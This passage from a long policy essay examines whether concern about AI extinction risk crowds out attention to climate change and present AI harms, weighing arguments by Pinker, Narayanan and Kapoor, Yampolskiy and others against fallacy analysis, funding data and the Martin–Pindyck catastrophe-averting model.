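Acemoglu's own case was partly about the future. In his working paper *Harms of AI* (2021), he conceded that there was "no conclusive evidence" that the harms he described were imminent or substantial, but he wanted people to understand them before they became hard or impossible to reverse. People who work on AI risk give the same reason for starting early.

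The present-harms version spread in 2023, as talk of extinction went mainstream. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the greatest risks of a technology have historically come from the people who control it. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* urged people to discuss "real challenges" instead of hypothetical extinction. It argued that forecasts become useless for planning as they reach further ahead. It also named climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as more pressing, which combined the present-harms version with Pinker's.

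Some of these writers would take much less away from AI risk than others would. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), from the American think tank Brookings, accepts that future AI could pose extreme risks but puts more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus. Either group could support a modest budget for preventing an AI catastrophe without contradicting its position.

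*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the existential-risk thesis as primarily "an ideological distraction". It argues that, sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good first speculated about an intelligence explosion, nobody has observed sustained recursive self-improvement or the other steps that would lead to disaster. But the warnings are mostly about future systems, so not having observed these steps by 2025 is weak evidence against them.

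In 2026 Ball and others made the argument again in response to Coxon. Ball writes in Prospect that the real answer to the warnings concerns "the framing", not the probabilities. He complains that interviewers treat the people who build AI as the experts on it and outside critics as an afterthought. One of his biggest concerns is that society's infatuation with AI gives power to an industry that seems to care less and less about privacy, copyright and democracy. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who warns that if we regulate for "a future fantasy", we "lose sight of where the real power lies".

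Ball has a point about who gets interviewed, but he still has to consider how likely the danger is, because Stilgoe's warning applies only if the danger is a fantasy. If the chance of extinction were one in ten, interviewing a better range of people would not change it.

In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, an essay for the magazine Liberal Currents, the political scientist Nicholas Grossman (2026) allows that existential risk "deserves some attention" but thinks that fixating on it means ignoring what AI is doing to people now. He writes that the American armed forces relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran and bombed an elementary school, killing more than a hundred children. He also cites the insurer UnitedHealth, which allegedly used a model with a huge error rate to refuse claims.

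Grossman argues that such harm often comes from people overrating AI. Warnings that AI will soon outthink everybody could therefore add to the harm, since an officer who believes them might check the machine's targets less carefully. The officer might equally become more careful after hearing that such systems pursue goals nobody gave them.

In *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), software engineer Ian Duncan focuses on the problem of cheap AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure. He also accuses a few companies of using fear of superintelligence to lock everyone else out of the technology. One of his section headings, "The meteor eats the budget", summarizes Pinker's point about a finite budget. Yet the problem Duncan focuses on overlaps with the one he wants people to stop worrying about. A hospital that fixes the flaws in its software is safer both from a criminal with an AI tool and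 from a swarm of agents that has escaped from a test.

Grossman and Duncan both suggest that fear of extinction is convenient for somebody. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied to the stronger charge that companies spread it on purpose to advertise their products, shut out competitors or distract people from nearer harms. He pointed out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey is good evidence that the fear is widespread outside the companies, but people who sincerely hold it can still distract others from nearer harms without meaning to.

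The journalist Brian Merchant, a critic of big technology companies, is sure that AI will not exterminate anyone. But in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) thinks the idea that it could may help fuel the movement against those companies. If he is right, concern about extinction and concern about the companies increase each other, and the distraction hypothesis is false even if the extinction story is too. Experiments can test whether raising one concern raises the other.

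### Sincere, wrong and counterproductive

The most careful argument related to Pinker's comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 essay with Lazar and Howard, and Sayash Kapoor. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet and that people should not think of it as a separate species. They expect it to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

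In an October 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor begin by agreeing with their opponents that society spends far too little on preventing catastrophes. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a virus that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for one or two dollars per person a year. Governments didn't make those preparations, and even after COVID they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in a worse state, because its specialists hardly study catastrophes. They even say that Amodei's warning about agents taking over the internet at least deserves investigation.

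Narayanan and Kapoor reject the warnings of extinction. They complain that most of the public debate has been about whether the people giving these warnings are right or are lying to promote their companies. They think these people are sincere but wrong, and are making AI safety harder to achieve. Their main example is press coverage. The summer's break-ins, which really happened, produced a few headlines, while Coxon's prediction got far more attention.

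Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is closer to Pinker's 2026 letter than to the argument he made in 2018, when he took the budget as fixed. They want a bigger budget, and would spend much of it on protection against engineered viruses and cyberattacks, which Pinker considered inflated threats in 2018. They think talk of extinction draws attention away from better-founded dangers that AI makes worse, whereas Pinker was then worried about the climate and nuclear weapons.

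Their own examples make it less clear that dropping the talk of extinction would help. Experts gave sober, well-supported warnings about pandemics for years, and governments mostly ignored them. By their account, the sober news about the break-ins did not reach the public either, and AI safety got the public's attention only when Coxon mentioned extinction. That attention may have led to bad policy or none, but sober warnings have a poor record too.

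They also cite Gallup polls in which only about half a per cent of people name AI or advancing technology as the most important problem. Many more say they are concerned about AI when asked about it specifically. Since so few people rank it first, AI can hardly have replaced climate change as the top concern for many.

### When AI is the focal problem

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has worked on AI safety for about fifteen years and believes that nobody can ever control a superintelligence. On the podcast The Great Simplification (September 2026), he described a talk he had given at a climate conference. He had argued that the planet might take a hundred years to boil you alive, but AI would kill you in two or three, "so just prioritize risks". He said a superintelligence would either solve the climate problem easily or kill everyone, in which case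 "you're not gonna be around to worry about it". The host, Nate Hagens, who has spent much of his career on energy and ecology, called this "a Dr. Strangelove logic".

Pinker also asked people to "prioritize the threats", and Yampolskiy uses almost the same words to put AI first and the climate last. He says his audience took the point well. But his argument leaves out the permanent ban on superintelligence that he is campaigning for. If governments agree to the ban, superintelligence will neither kill us nor fix the climate, so we will need the people who kept working on clean energy.

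The date is also much less certain than "two, three years" suggests. In the same interview, Yampolskiy said AI might begin to improve itself in about 2027, but he did not know how long the process would take after that.

Few people who fear AI go this far. Coxon wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger", which ranks AI above climate change and nuclear weapons but isn't a call to stop working on them. Critics sometimes read such claims as dismissive. *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) accuses longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, of describing the climate crisis too optimistically. It quotes the researcher John Halstead, who saw little evidence that climate change is a direct existential risk. Halstead could be right about that and still think that warming will be terrible for hundreds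 of millions of people. The complaint about tone is fairer, because readers who see a "but" after every sentence on the harm of climate change may well conclude that the harm doesn't matter much.

Hinton explicitly refused to dismiss climate change when he warned about AI in May 2023, just after he left Google. South China Morning Post's *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be ‘more urgent’ than climate change* carries the Reuters interview in which he said "I wouldn't like to devalue climate change" and called it a huge risk too. He thought AI might be more urgent because nobody knew what to do about it, whereas for the climate "you just stop burning carbon". Fortune (2023) introduced the same remarks by telling readers that even the threat of climate change "doesn't compare to A.I." A reader who saw only that line would have concluded that Hinton thought the climate hardly mattered.

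The British environmentalist Jonathon Porritt has moved towards Hinton's position. He used to talk mainly about AI's energy and water use and assumed that anything from Silicon Valley must be bad. After looking into AI more seriously, he placed it "right up there" with the climate crisis and nuclear war as an existential risk in *CALLING THE ODDS ON DOOMSDAY*, without downgrading either of the other two.

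### Which problem is the focal one?

Pinker, Kaplan, Ball and the Noema essay all contrast a danger they present as real with one they present as imaginary. Yampolskiy does not call climate change imaginary, but he too thinks effort spent on it would be better spent on a more pressing danger. As Freitas-Groff pointed out about Pinker, the choice of which danger to focus on needs its own evidence.

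These writers disagree about which other threats are serious. Pinker called climate change and nuclear war unmistakable threats, but Palladium lists both among the apocalypses that failed to arrive, and Smith-Ruiu keeps only war as a reason for doomerism. Kaplan's first example of a real risk is biological warfare, while in 2018 Pinker used bioterrorism as an example of an inflated one. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is by two writers who have spent much of their careers separating the real risks of climate change from what they regard as the environmental movement's "anti-technology apocalypticism". The title refers dismissively to the habit of putting a number on the chance of an AI catastrophe. The two writers distrust alarm about AI for similar reasons, but still want companies and governments to deal with the technology's real dangers.

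Anyone who crossed out every danger that one of these writers considers overblown would be left with little except solar storms and supervolcanoes.

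## Does a bigger problem make another one unimportant?

Suppose Stokes is right that climate change is a bigger problem than AI by any measure. People who make the crowding-out argument draw three conclusions from this: that AI risk is not real, that it is real but should get less money and attention, and that talking about it harms work on the climate. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others. A climate campaigner might believe that AI could kill everyone and still think her government spends too much on preventing it. An AI researcher might think the money is well spent but that his colleagues' interviews about extinction harm work on the climate.

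Pinker makes all three claims in his 2018 essay. His comparison with the Y2K bug implies that AI risk is not real, his call to prioritise suggests giving it less attention, and his warning about diluted urgency concerns harm to work on other problems.

Even researchers who classify objections to concern about AI risk have trouble separating claims about priorities from claims about the size of the danger. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists "Something Else is More Important" as an objection about priorities. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), uses his scheme and separates objections about priorities from technical ones, such as doubts that anyone can build artificial general intelligence. But it counts the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated" as an objection about priorities, although the statement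 is about how big the danger is.

### What a shortage can show

A shortage of money, time or attention can be a reason to spend less on AI risk or to talk about it less. But it isn't evidence that AI is safe, because it is a fact about people's resources rather than about AI. Similarly, a hospital with one free bed and two patients has to turn one away, but that doesn't mean the patient is well.

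The version of the argument about present harms has the same limit. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* as a series of numbered premises, which they think are mostly unsupported. The argument's conclusion is only that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today. Even if every premise were true, AI might still kill everyone.

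Pinker more or less accepts this. After several paragraphs on how talk of doom makes people despair, he concedes that "people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real", and turns to whether anyone can estimate the risks. His 2019 email to Coyne, *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, also relies on what AI researchers think rather than on the idea that people can only worry about so much. So he doesn't make the mistake of inferring that AI is safe because people are busy with other problems. His concession goes slightly too far, though. People's emotions can't make a risk unreal, but they do matter to how one should talk about it, since even a true warning is a bad one if it makes everybody give up.

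Other people do make the crude mistake, partly because it is hard to notice in ordinary language. Philosophers call it *argumentum ad consequentiam* when someone argues that a claim is true because its truth would be good, or false because its truth would be bad. *And then you are left holding the baby!* (Van Eemeren and Garssen, 2019) gives the example of a woman who thinks the sun will probably never stop working because life on Earth would otherwise become impossible. Consequences can be a reason to do something, but not to believe a claim about how the world is.

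The two researchers argue that vague wording makes the mistake harder to see. If a speaker says that something "cannot be seen as" true, listeners may hear either a claim about the facts or advice. The researchers had a small sample of 31 adults read short conversations and rate the last remark from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Vague wording raised the fallacy's average score from 2.1 to 3.1, which is still on the unreasonable side of the scale. Sound arguments about what to do scored 5.6.

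"We should not take AI risk seriously" can mean either that the probability of harm is negligible or that other problems deserve more attention. Because the claim is ambiguous, a reader who hears a good argument that ministers are short of time may conclude that AI is harmless.

### Relative privation

Dismissing a problem because a worse one exists is a common mistake, which Bowell (2023) calls the fallacy of relative privation in *Whataboutisms*, an article in *Informal Logic*. One of her examples is a radio listener who heard that President Trump wanted to ban some vape pod flavours and texted in to ask, "What about guns?" If the listener meant that the government should leave vaping alone until it had dealt with guns, that was also a false choice, because a government can surely do both. Bowell thinks this reading is probably uncharitable, since the listener may only have been complaining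 that nobody was doing anything about guns.

Stokes deserves the same charity. When she complains about the attention going to AI, she may be asking for more action on the climate, not less on anything else. Bowell cites a good argument of this kind by the journalist Owen Jones. In March 2020, when the coronavirus had killed just over 3,000 people, Jones pointed out that air pollution kills seven million a year. He called action against the virus "necessary and pressing", and argued that if governments could move that fast for a virus, they could do the same for the climate. The virus went on to kill millions of people, so anyone who had used his figures to dismiss it would soon have been proved wrong.

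The relative importance of problems should sometimes decide which one gets attention, because some resources cannot be divided. If two presidents have one hour left in a meeting, the second most important subject may get nothing. In *Skepticism and the Fallacy of Relative Privation* (2016), the neurologist Steven Novella says the argument is usually invalid unless people are choosing between competing interests with limited resources. Otherwise, he says, it depends on an unstated premise that importance alone should decide what people work on. He thinks they should also consider what they are good at, whether others are already working on the problem, and how much difference they can make.

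Novella also distinguishes what a society should do from what each person should do. A country might well spend its research money in proportion to the size of its problems, but it would be absurd for every scientist to work on the most urgent one. A climate summit can therefore leave AI off its agenda without implying that nobody should work on AI.

Judging problems by rank alone would also dismiss problems other than AI risk. Novella was answering the science writer John Horgan, who, in Novella's sarcastic summary, wanted sceptics to end all war before they tackled lesser problems such as quackery and global warming. Pinker's own list includes both climate change and nuclear war. Unless they are equally bad, the worse one could be used to dismiss the other. Since Pinker keeps both, he cannot be judging them by rank alone.

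Pinker gives a clearer example in the 2018 essay, where he writes approvingly that people could track asteroids and nudge dangerous ones off course, and could cool a supervolcano by pumping water through it. He calls such disasters hypothetical and far in the future, and both are much less pressing than climate change, but he doesn't complain that working on them would make people feel less urgency about bigger problems. He seems to accept that a less pressing danger can deserve some effort if there is something useful to do about it.

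### Alexander's test cases

The day after his reply to Acemoglu, Alexander returned to the question in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (2021). Some readers had defended Acemoglu by saying that the public has only so much interest in AI, so worry about superintelligence draws attention away from unemployment and autonomous weapons. Alexander agreed that this might make sense, then tested the argument by writing six more sentences of the same form.

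Two of the six arguments closely match the AI case, because each sets a large, speculative danger against a smaller one that is already here. One is that instead of worrying about nuclear war, we should worry about smaller current conflicts, such as the civil war then going on in Ethiopia. The other is that instead of worrying about pandemic preparedness, we should worry about the people now dying of ordinary diseases such as pneumonia. The remaining four contrast police brutality with police faking evidence, Republican obstruction in Congress with new COVID variants in poor countries, lobbying by drug companies with lobbying by fossil fuel companies, and racism against black Americans with racism against Uyghurs. Alexander thought all six sounded strange and could not remember hearing anything like them.

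Alexander borrowed two terms from economics. Two concerns are complements if more of one raises the other, and substitutes if it lowers the other. Concerns about police brutality and faked evidence are probably complements, because somebody who has heard about one is readier to believe the other. Concerns about Congress and COVID are neither. They compete for newspaper space, but only in the way that grapes and rockets compete for land and labour, and nobody considers grapes and rockets substitutes. The argument made by Acemoglu's defenders works only if concerns about present and future AI are substitutes. Alexander asked sarcastically whether these were the only two substitutes "in the entire intellectual universe".

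He admitted that it is hard to tell whether two particular concerns are complements or substitutes. Climate change and AI look unrelated, like Congress and COVID, so one might expect concern about one to have little effect on concern about the other. They could even be complements when it comes to data centres, since campaigners who want to cut emissions and those who want to slow AI down might both ask for limits on computing.

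The model is useful, but the oddness of the six sentences is weak evidence that no trade-off exists, partly because people do say such things. Horgan did, if Novella's summary is fair. Bowell notes that during the pandemic people compared it with annual deaths from influenza or on the roads to question the attention it was getting. That comparison is very close to Alexander's sentence about pneumonia.

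A sentence can also sound odd because it is rude rather than false. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) examines how people react to putting a price on things they hold sacred, such as human organs or the right to adopt a child. People responded with moral outrage, an attitude the paper sums up as "To compare is to destroy." It also notes that people's choices may contradict what they say about such values. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) adds that people often accept these trade-offs once somebody presents them as routine or tragic. A health minister who would never say in public what a child's life is worth still has to sign a budget that leaves some treatments out.

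These experiments show that people will avoid mentioning a trade-off that exists. They do not show that AI and the climate compete, because they set sacred things against money rather than one good cause against another. Researchers have also measured whether worry about one threat lowers worry about another.

Alexander partly saw this problem. He suggested there may be a "gentleman's agreement" among causes to promote themselves without attacking one another, and that people break it only when they think another cause is worthless and so see no loss in cutting its funding. He gives the example of disability activists who, he says, find the idea of curing disabilities offensive and so are happy to propose spending the research money on support for disabled people. If he is right, writers say "instead of worrying about superintelligence" because they have already decided, for reasons other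 than the bigger problem, that superintelligence is a joke.

His sentence about pandemics is still a good test of whether we should set priorities by rank alone. In 2019 pneumonia was killing enormous numbers of people, while the next pandemic had not yet killed anyone. Few people would now call that a good reason to neglect pandemic preparedness.

### Assuming the risk away

Freitas-Groff made a similar objection to Pinker in 2018 when he wrote that the worry about resources "begs the question". In logic, to beg the question is to assume what one is supposed to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the logician Richard Whately, an argument that free speech is good for the state because it is in the community's interest that everyone may express their sentiments freely, where the reason only restates the conclusion.

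On this view, Pinker assumed that AI is not a serious risk. That is a fair criticism of his paragraph on the finite budget but not of his whole essay, which gives separate reasons for thinking AI scenarios far-fetched. The case for ignoring AI depends on whether those reasons are good, because a shortage of money and worry cannot replace them.

Whether a risk deserves money depends on what the money would achieve as well as on how serious the risk is, so Freitas-Groff's rule that AI deserves resources if and only if the risk is serious is a little too simple. Pinker mentions that a burst of gamma rays from a collapsed star could destroy the ozone layer. That would be catastrophic, but money spent on preventing it would be wasted, because nobody can stop a gamma-ray burst. An asteroid strike is very unlikely, but looking for asteroids is cheap and could give people time to deflect one.

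### A version that would work

Pinker's argument can be repaired by dropping the comparison of whole problems and asking about the next unit of money, time or attention:

1. The next unit spent on AI risk would do little good.
2. If AI risk did not get that unit, some other problem would.
3. The other problem would make better use of it.
4. People should use limited resources where they do the most good.
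5. So the other problem should get the unit instead.

This argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first four steps has to accept the fifth. None of the steps is about which problem is bigger. The size of climate change matters only so far as it affects what the next unit would achieve. The conclusion is also modest enough that someone could accept it about the next million pounds and still want to keep every current AI safety researcher, because the first few people on a problem may do far more good than the next few.

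Step 1 is the claim that work on AI risk has a low marginal value. This could be true because the risk is too improbable for the work to matter, because researchers have no useful ideas, or because so many people already work on it that one more would add little. Each of these reasons needs evidence about AI. Evidence about other problems, such as a flood in Assam, can't show whether alignment research is making progress.

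Step 2 holds only if work on one problem really takes attention or resources away from another. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) describe "a false appearance of scarcity" and say that AI safety is never an either-or matter. This dismisses the possibility too quickly, because an engineer's time is certainly scarce. Swoboda and colleagues more carefully say that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, but that some trade-offs are possible. For example, removing bias and abuse from a model's training data might be a priority for somebody worried about the harm AI does now but useless to somebody worried about extinction. In discussing a related argument, Swoboda and colleagues add that anyone who thinks that pursuing two approaches at once would take too many resources has to show it.

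It also matters how much attention AI risk could take from other problems. In 2018 Freitas-Groff could not see how a small number of people working on alignment could be a serious problem. The number has grown since, but AI risk still takes up much less of most people's attention than entertainment does. Alexander tried a seventh sentence, "Instead of worrying about sports and fashion, we should worry about global climate change". It sounded less odd to him than the other six, but he still rarely heard it. If the total amount of attention is fixed, there is much more to divert from sport than from AI safety.

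The claim that warnings about AI harm other work also depends on the warnings displacing that work. Even if every article about AI drew a few supporters away from the climate movement, one would still have to weigh that loss against whatever good the article did. Schools hold fire drills, for example, even though children miss part of a maths lesson, because a fire would be much worse.

Step 3 is easy to overlook because people tend to assume that whatever AI risk work loses will go to the problem they care about most. Alexander doubted that the money would go there, since the people who fund AI risk work have other interests. It is also doubtful that the talent would. A machine-learning researcher whom Pinker persuaded to give up AI safety might design better wind turbines, but she would probably get a much larger offer from a company that wanted her to make AI more powerful.

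## How to divide money and effort among several catastrophes

A government with a spare billion dollars can divide it among several threats. If it wants each additional dollar to do the most good, the best split depends partly on how much money each problem already gets.

### What the next dollar is worth

People who plan research or charitable giving often assume that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the money spent on a problem does the same amount of good. Going from $1 million to $2 million would then achieve as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. If a problem has a weight of a and already gets x dollars, the next dollar is worth a/x. The weight combines how bad the problem is with how much a given percentage increase in spending would help, so a terrible problem that nobody could do anything about has a weight of zero.

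Suppose returns are logarithmic, and climate change has ten times the weight of AI risk but gets a thousand times the money. The next dollar spent on climate change then does 10/1,000, or a hundredth, as much good as the next dollar spent on AI risk, even though climate change is assumed to be the bigger problem. The gap shrinks as AI risk gets more money, and disappears once it gets a tenth as much as climate change. The best split is therefore in proportion to the weights, which gives the biggest problem the most money but never all of it.

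The assumption has some support. In *Part 4*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) predicts logarithmic returns in areas that contain many different one-off problems, such as a field of research or lobbying for a range of policies. He finds the pattern in evidence including data on drug approvals and the history of research. None of this evidence is about AI safety, and much of the world's climate spending goes on building the same few things repeatedly rather than on one-off problems.

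The hundredfold advantage also depends heavily on how quickly returns fall. If a thousand times the money made the next dollar only ten times less useful, a dollar would do equal good on both problems. If returns did not fall at all, the climate dollar would do ten times as much good. Returns sometimes even rise. Half a flood barrier keeps out no water, so a town that can afford only one barrier should finish it before starting another. Returns have also risen in clean energy. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost of electricity from solar panels fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2024, so each dollar now buys far more clean power. It credits early investment and government support with making renewable energy competitive.

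The formula is least reliable for very small budgets, because it makes the first dollar infinitely valuable, which cannot be right for a problem nobody knows how to work on. If Yampolskiy is correct that no one can ever control a superintelligence, alignment research has a weight close to zero, and its small budget is no reason to give it more. Money spent campaigning for the ban he wants might still do some good.

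### What climate change and AI safety get now

The headline figures put the ratio of climate spending to AI safety funding at roughly a thousand to one. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the world put about $2.06 trillion into climate projects in 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, lists what the main funders of AI safety gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Its entries add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses, some of the money appears twice, and the list leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on safety themselves.

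Most climate finance is investment, though, which investors expect to get back. Households spent about $330 billion in 2024 on things like electric cars and heat pumps, which they wanted partly for other reasons. Only $134 billion of that year's climate finance was grants. Donations are more comparable to AI safety grants. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024 to limit climate change.

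| Spending | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All climate finance | 2025 (estimate) | $2.06 trillion |
| Grants within climate finance | 2024 | $134 billion |
| Gifts towards limiting climate change | 2024 | $11.7–18.4 billion |
| AI safety grants | 2025 | about $0.55 billion |
| AI safety grants | 2026 (expected) | about $1.8 billion |

If we count only gifts, climate work gets just six to ten times what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. Someone who thinks climate change matters ten times as much as AI risk would then find the next dollar about equally useful on either, and the hundredfold advantage would disappear.

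The right comparison depends on who is deciding. A donor should probably compare what other donors give to each problem, because a foundation that funds a campaign to close coal plants is doing something quite different from a family buying a heat pump. A finance ministry deciding on subsidies has more reason to compare total spending, which for climate change runs to trillions of dollars. The claim that AI safety is a thousand times more neglected than climate change relies on total spending, the comparison that most favors AI safety.

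AI safety is also much less neglected than it was. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. The total for 2026 is at least 36 times that. If the weight of the problem had stayed the same, then by a/x a dollar today would do less than a thirtieth as much good as a dollar did in 2020. The weight has probably risen, because there are now powerful systems to study and more researchers who know how, but it would need to have risen at least 36-fold to make up the difference.

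Pinker's finite budget includes brainpower as well as money, and in AI safety brainpower seems to be the tighter limit. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the bulletin, tells applicants that they would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that this money would usually go unspent if the organisation hired one person fewer. Recruiters have reason to make a job sound important, but the grants being made are large by the field's old standards. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that two of its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for a single laboratory, Redwood Research.

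### When one extinction risk lowers the value of preventing another

One catastrophe can crowd out another even if money is unlimited, because preventing an AI catastrophe achieves little if something else is going to kill everyone anyway.

Let p1 be the chance that the focal problem causes human extinction and p2 the chance that AI does, and suppose the two are independent. Humanity survives both with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2). Removing the risk from AI raises that to 1 − p1, a gain of (1 − p1)p2. Without the focal problem, the gain would be p2. So the focal problem's only effect on the value of dealing with AI is to multiply it by 1 − p1.

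If p1 is 0.01, work on AI risk keeps 99 per cent of its value. If p2 is 0.1, for example, eliminating the risk from AI would improve humanity's chances by 9.9 percentage points instead of 10. If p1 is 0.9, the gain is only 1 percentage point, so the work loses 90 per cent of its value. This kind of crowding out is therefore strong only for someone who thinks the focal problem is nearly certain to kill us all.

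Hardly anyone thinks climate change is almost certain to cause human extinction. Ord puts its chance of directly doing so this century very low, and Stokes bases her case on people who are dying now, whose deaths don't affect the probability of extinction. Yampolskiy comes much closer to believing that AI will kill everyone, and what he told the climate conference is sound in one respect. If AI were 99 per cent certain to kill everyone, removing another extinction risk would be worth only a hundredth as much. On Alexander's estimate for AI of at most one in three, such work would keep at least two thirds of its value.

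Even in the extreme case, the formula is a poor reason to give up on the second risk, because reducing it becomes more valuable if somebody deals with the first. With p1 at 0.9 and p2 at 0.1, humanity has a 9 per cent chance of surviving. Removing only the AI risk raises that to 10 per cent, and removing only the focal risk raises it to 90 per cent. Removing both raises it to 100 per cent, a gain of 91 points, while the two separate gains add up to only 82, so work on each risk is worth more if someone else is dealing with the other. The two risks may not be independent. If a hotter world made governments more reckless with AI, as Smith-Ruiu's remarks about connected dangers suggest it might, work on the climate would reduce both.

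### When society should avert one threat but not two

Most catastrophes would leave survivors, who would be poorer and would also have to pay for preventing the next one. Economics gives the crowding-out argument its best support in these cases. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several threats may be right to leave one alone even though removing it would be worth more than it cost.

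We can measure both the benefit and the cost of averting a threat as shares of consumption, meaning the goods and services that people use. Willingness to pay, w, is the largest share that society would permanently give up to be rid of the threat. The cost, τ, is the share that it would actually have to give up, through a permanent tax. If there were only one threat, society should avert it whenever w is greater than τ.

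With several threats, it matters how much poorer the first tax has already made people. Martin and Pindyck use a number, η, for how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. When η is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to somebody who has half as much to spend. They then turn each threat's w and τ into a benefit and a cost in terms of welfare:

B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

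The best set of threats to avert is the one with the highest score on this formula, where Σ means adding up the benefits and Π means multiplying the cost terms together:

(1 + ΣB) / Π(1 + K)

A programme that averts nothing scores 1. Averting an extra threat adds the same benefit as averting it alone would, but it multiplies the programme's total cost, so the cost grows faster as more threats are included.

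Suppose η is 2 and there are two large threats, each with a w of 0.20 and a τ of 0.18. For each threat, B is 0.25 and K is about 0.22, so averting only one scores 1.25/1.22, or 1.025, while averting both scores 1.009. With two small threats, each with a w of 0.02 and a τ of 0.01, averting both scores higher than averting only one.

| | Two large threats | Two small threats |
|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1.000 | 1.000 |
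| Avert one | 1.025 | 1.010 |
| Avert both | 1.009 | 1.020 |

Society should avert one of the large threats and live with the other, even though averting either one alone would be worth the cost. It should avert both of the small ones. Once society has decided to avert the first threat, averting the second is worthwhile only if its ratio of benefit to cost, B2/K2, is greater than 1 + B1, where B1 is the benefit of averting the first. This ratio is 1.14 for the large threats, below the required 1.25, and 2.02 for the small ones, above the required 1.02.

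A campaigner could use this argument without showing that AI risk is imaginary or that people have a fixed supply of worry. Even if a threat is real and the remedy is good value, society may still be right to spend the money on something else or not to spend it at all.

But the effect depends on prevention being extremely expensive. Using rough figures, Martin and Pindyck suppose that a climate catastrophe would come about once in 250 years, cut consumption by 20 per cent on average, and cost 4 per cent of consumption forever to prevent. If society paid for that, the benefit of averting one further threat would have to exceed its cost by 5 per cent when η is 2, and by 81 per cent when η is 4. A programme that cost 0.01 per cent of consumption would meet even the higher requirement if society were willing to pay just under 0.02 per cent for it. The AI safety grants expected for 2026 come to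 less than 0.01 per cent of the American economy alone.

Many small threats could together have the same effect. If every threat on a long list had a w of 0.020 and a τ of 0.015, the best policy would be to avert only 17 of them with η at 2, and only 6 with η at 4. This is the closest economics comes to Pinker's complaint about the growing list of dooms. It would apply to the real list if averting each new threat cost 1.5 per cent of everything people consume, but the money spent on most of them so far has only funded a few research institutes.

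Under the formula, the best choice can also be to leave the biggest threat alone. Martin and Pindyck describe three threats. The first has a B of 1 and a K of 0.5, and the other two each have a B of 0.6 and a K of 0.25. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first, which scores 1.33. Averting all three scores slightly higher, at 1.37, but averting only the second and third scores highest, at 1.41. Prioritising in the usual sense, by dealing with the worst threat first and then seeing what is left in the budget, gives the wrong answer here.

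Martin and Pindyck's rule can also exclude climate change. They apply it to seven threats, including a major pandemic, nuclear terrorism and floods, and find that if η is 2, society should avert five of them but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. If η is 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They stress that the numbers are rough, and AI is not among the seven threats. Still, anyone who used this model to dismiss AI risk would have to accept that it could also dismiss climate change, given a slightly different view of how much a dollar matters to the poor.

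Choosing to "avert one of the two" still leaves room to work on the other. Martin and Pindyck extend the model to cover reducing the chance of a catastrophe without eliminating it. On one natural assumption about costs, halving the chance of each of the two large threats in the table scores 1.025, exactly the same as removing one and ignoring the other. If the first steps against a threat cost less than the last ones, as they often do, halving both is better. The model limits the total effort, but people can spread it over as many threats as they like.

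Some precautions also work against more than one threat. Martin and Pindyck suggest treating nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism as a single problem if the same policy would prevent both. If one programme costing 18 per cent of consumption could remove both large threats, it would score 1.23, far above anything in the table. Defences against engineered viruses are a practical example, since they would be useful whether a terrorist or an AI had made the virus.

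The effect disappears when η is 1. The simple rule then works, and society should avert any threat if the benefit of averting it exceeds the cost. Martin and Pindyck note that economists usually put η between 2 and 5.

### Catastrophes that kill

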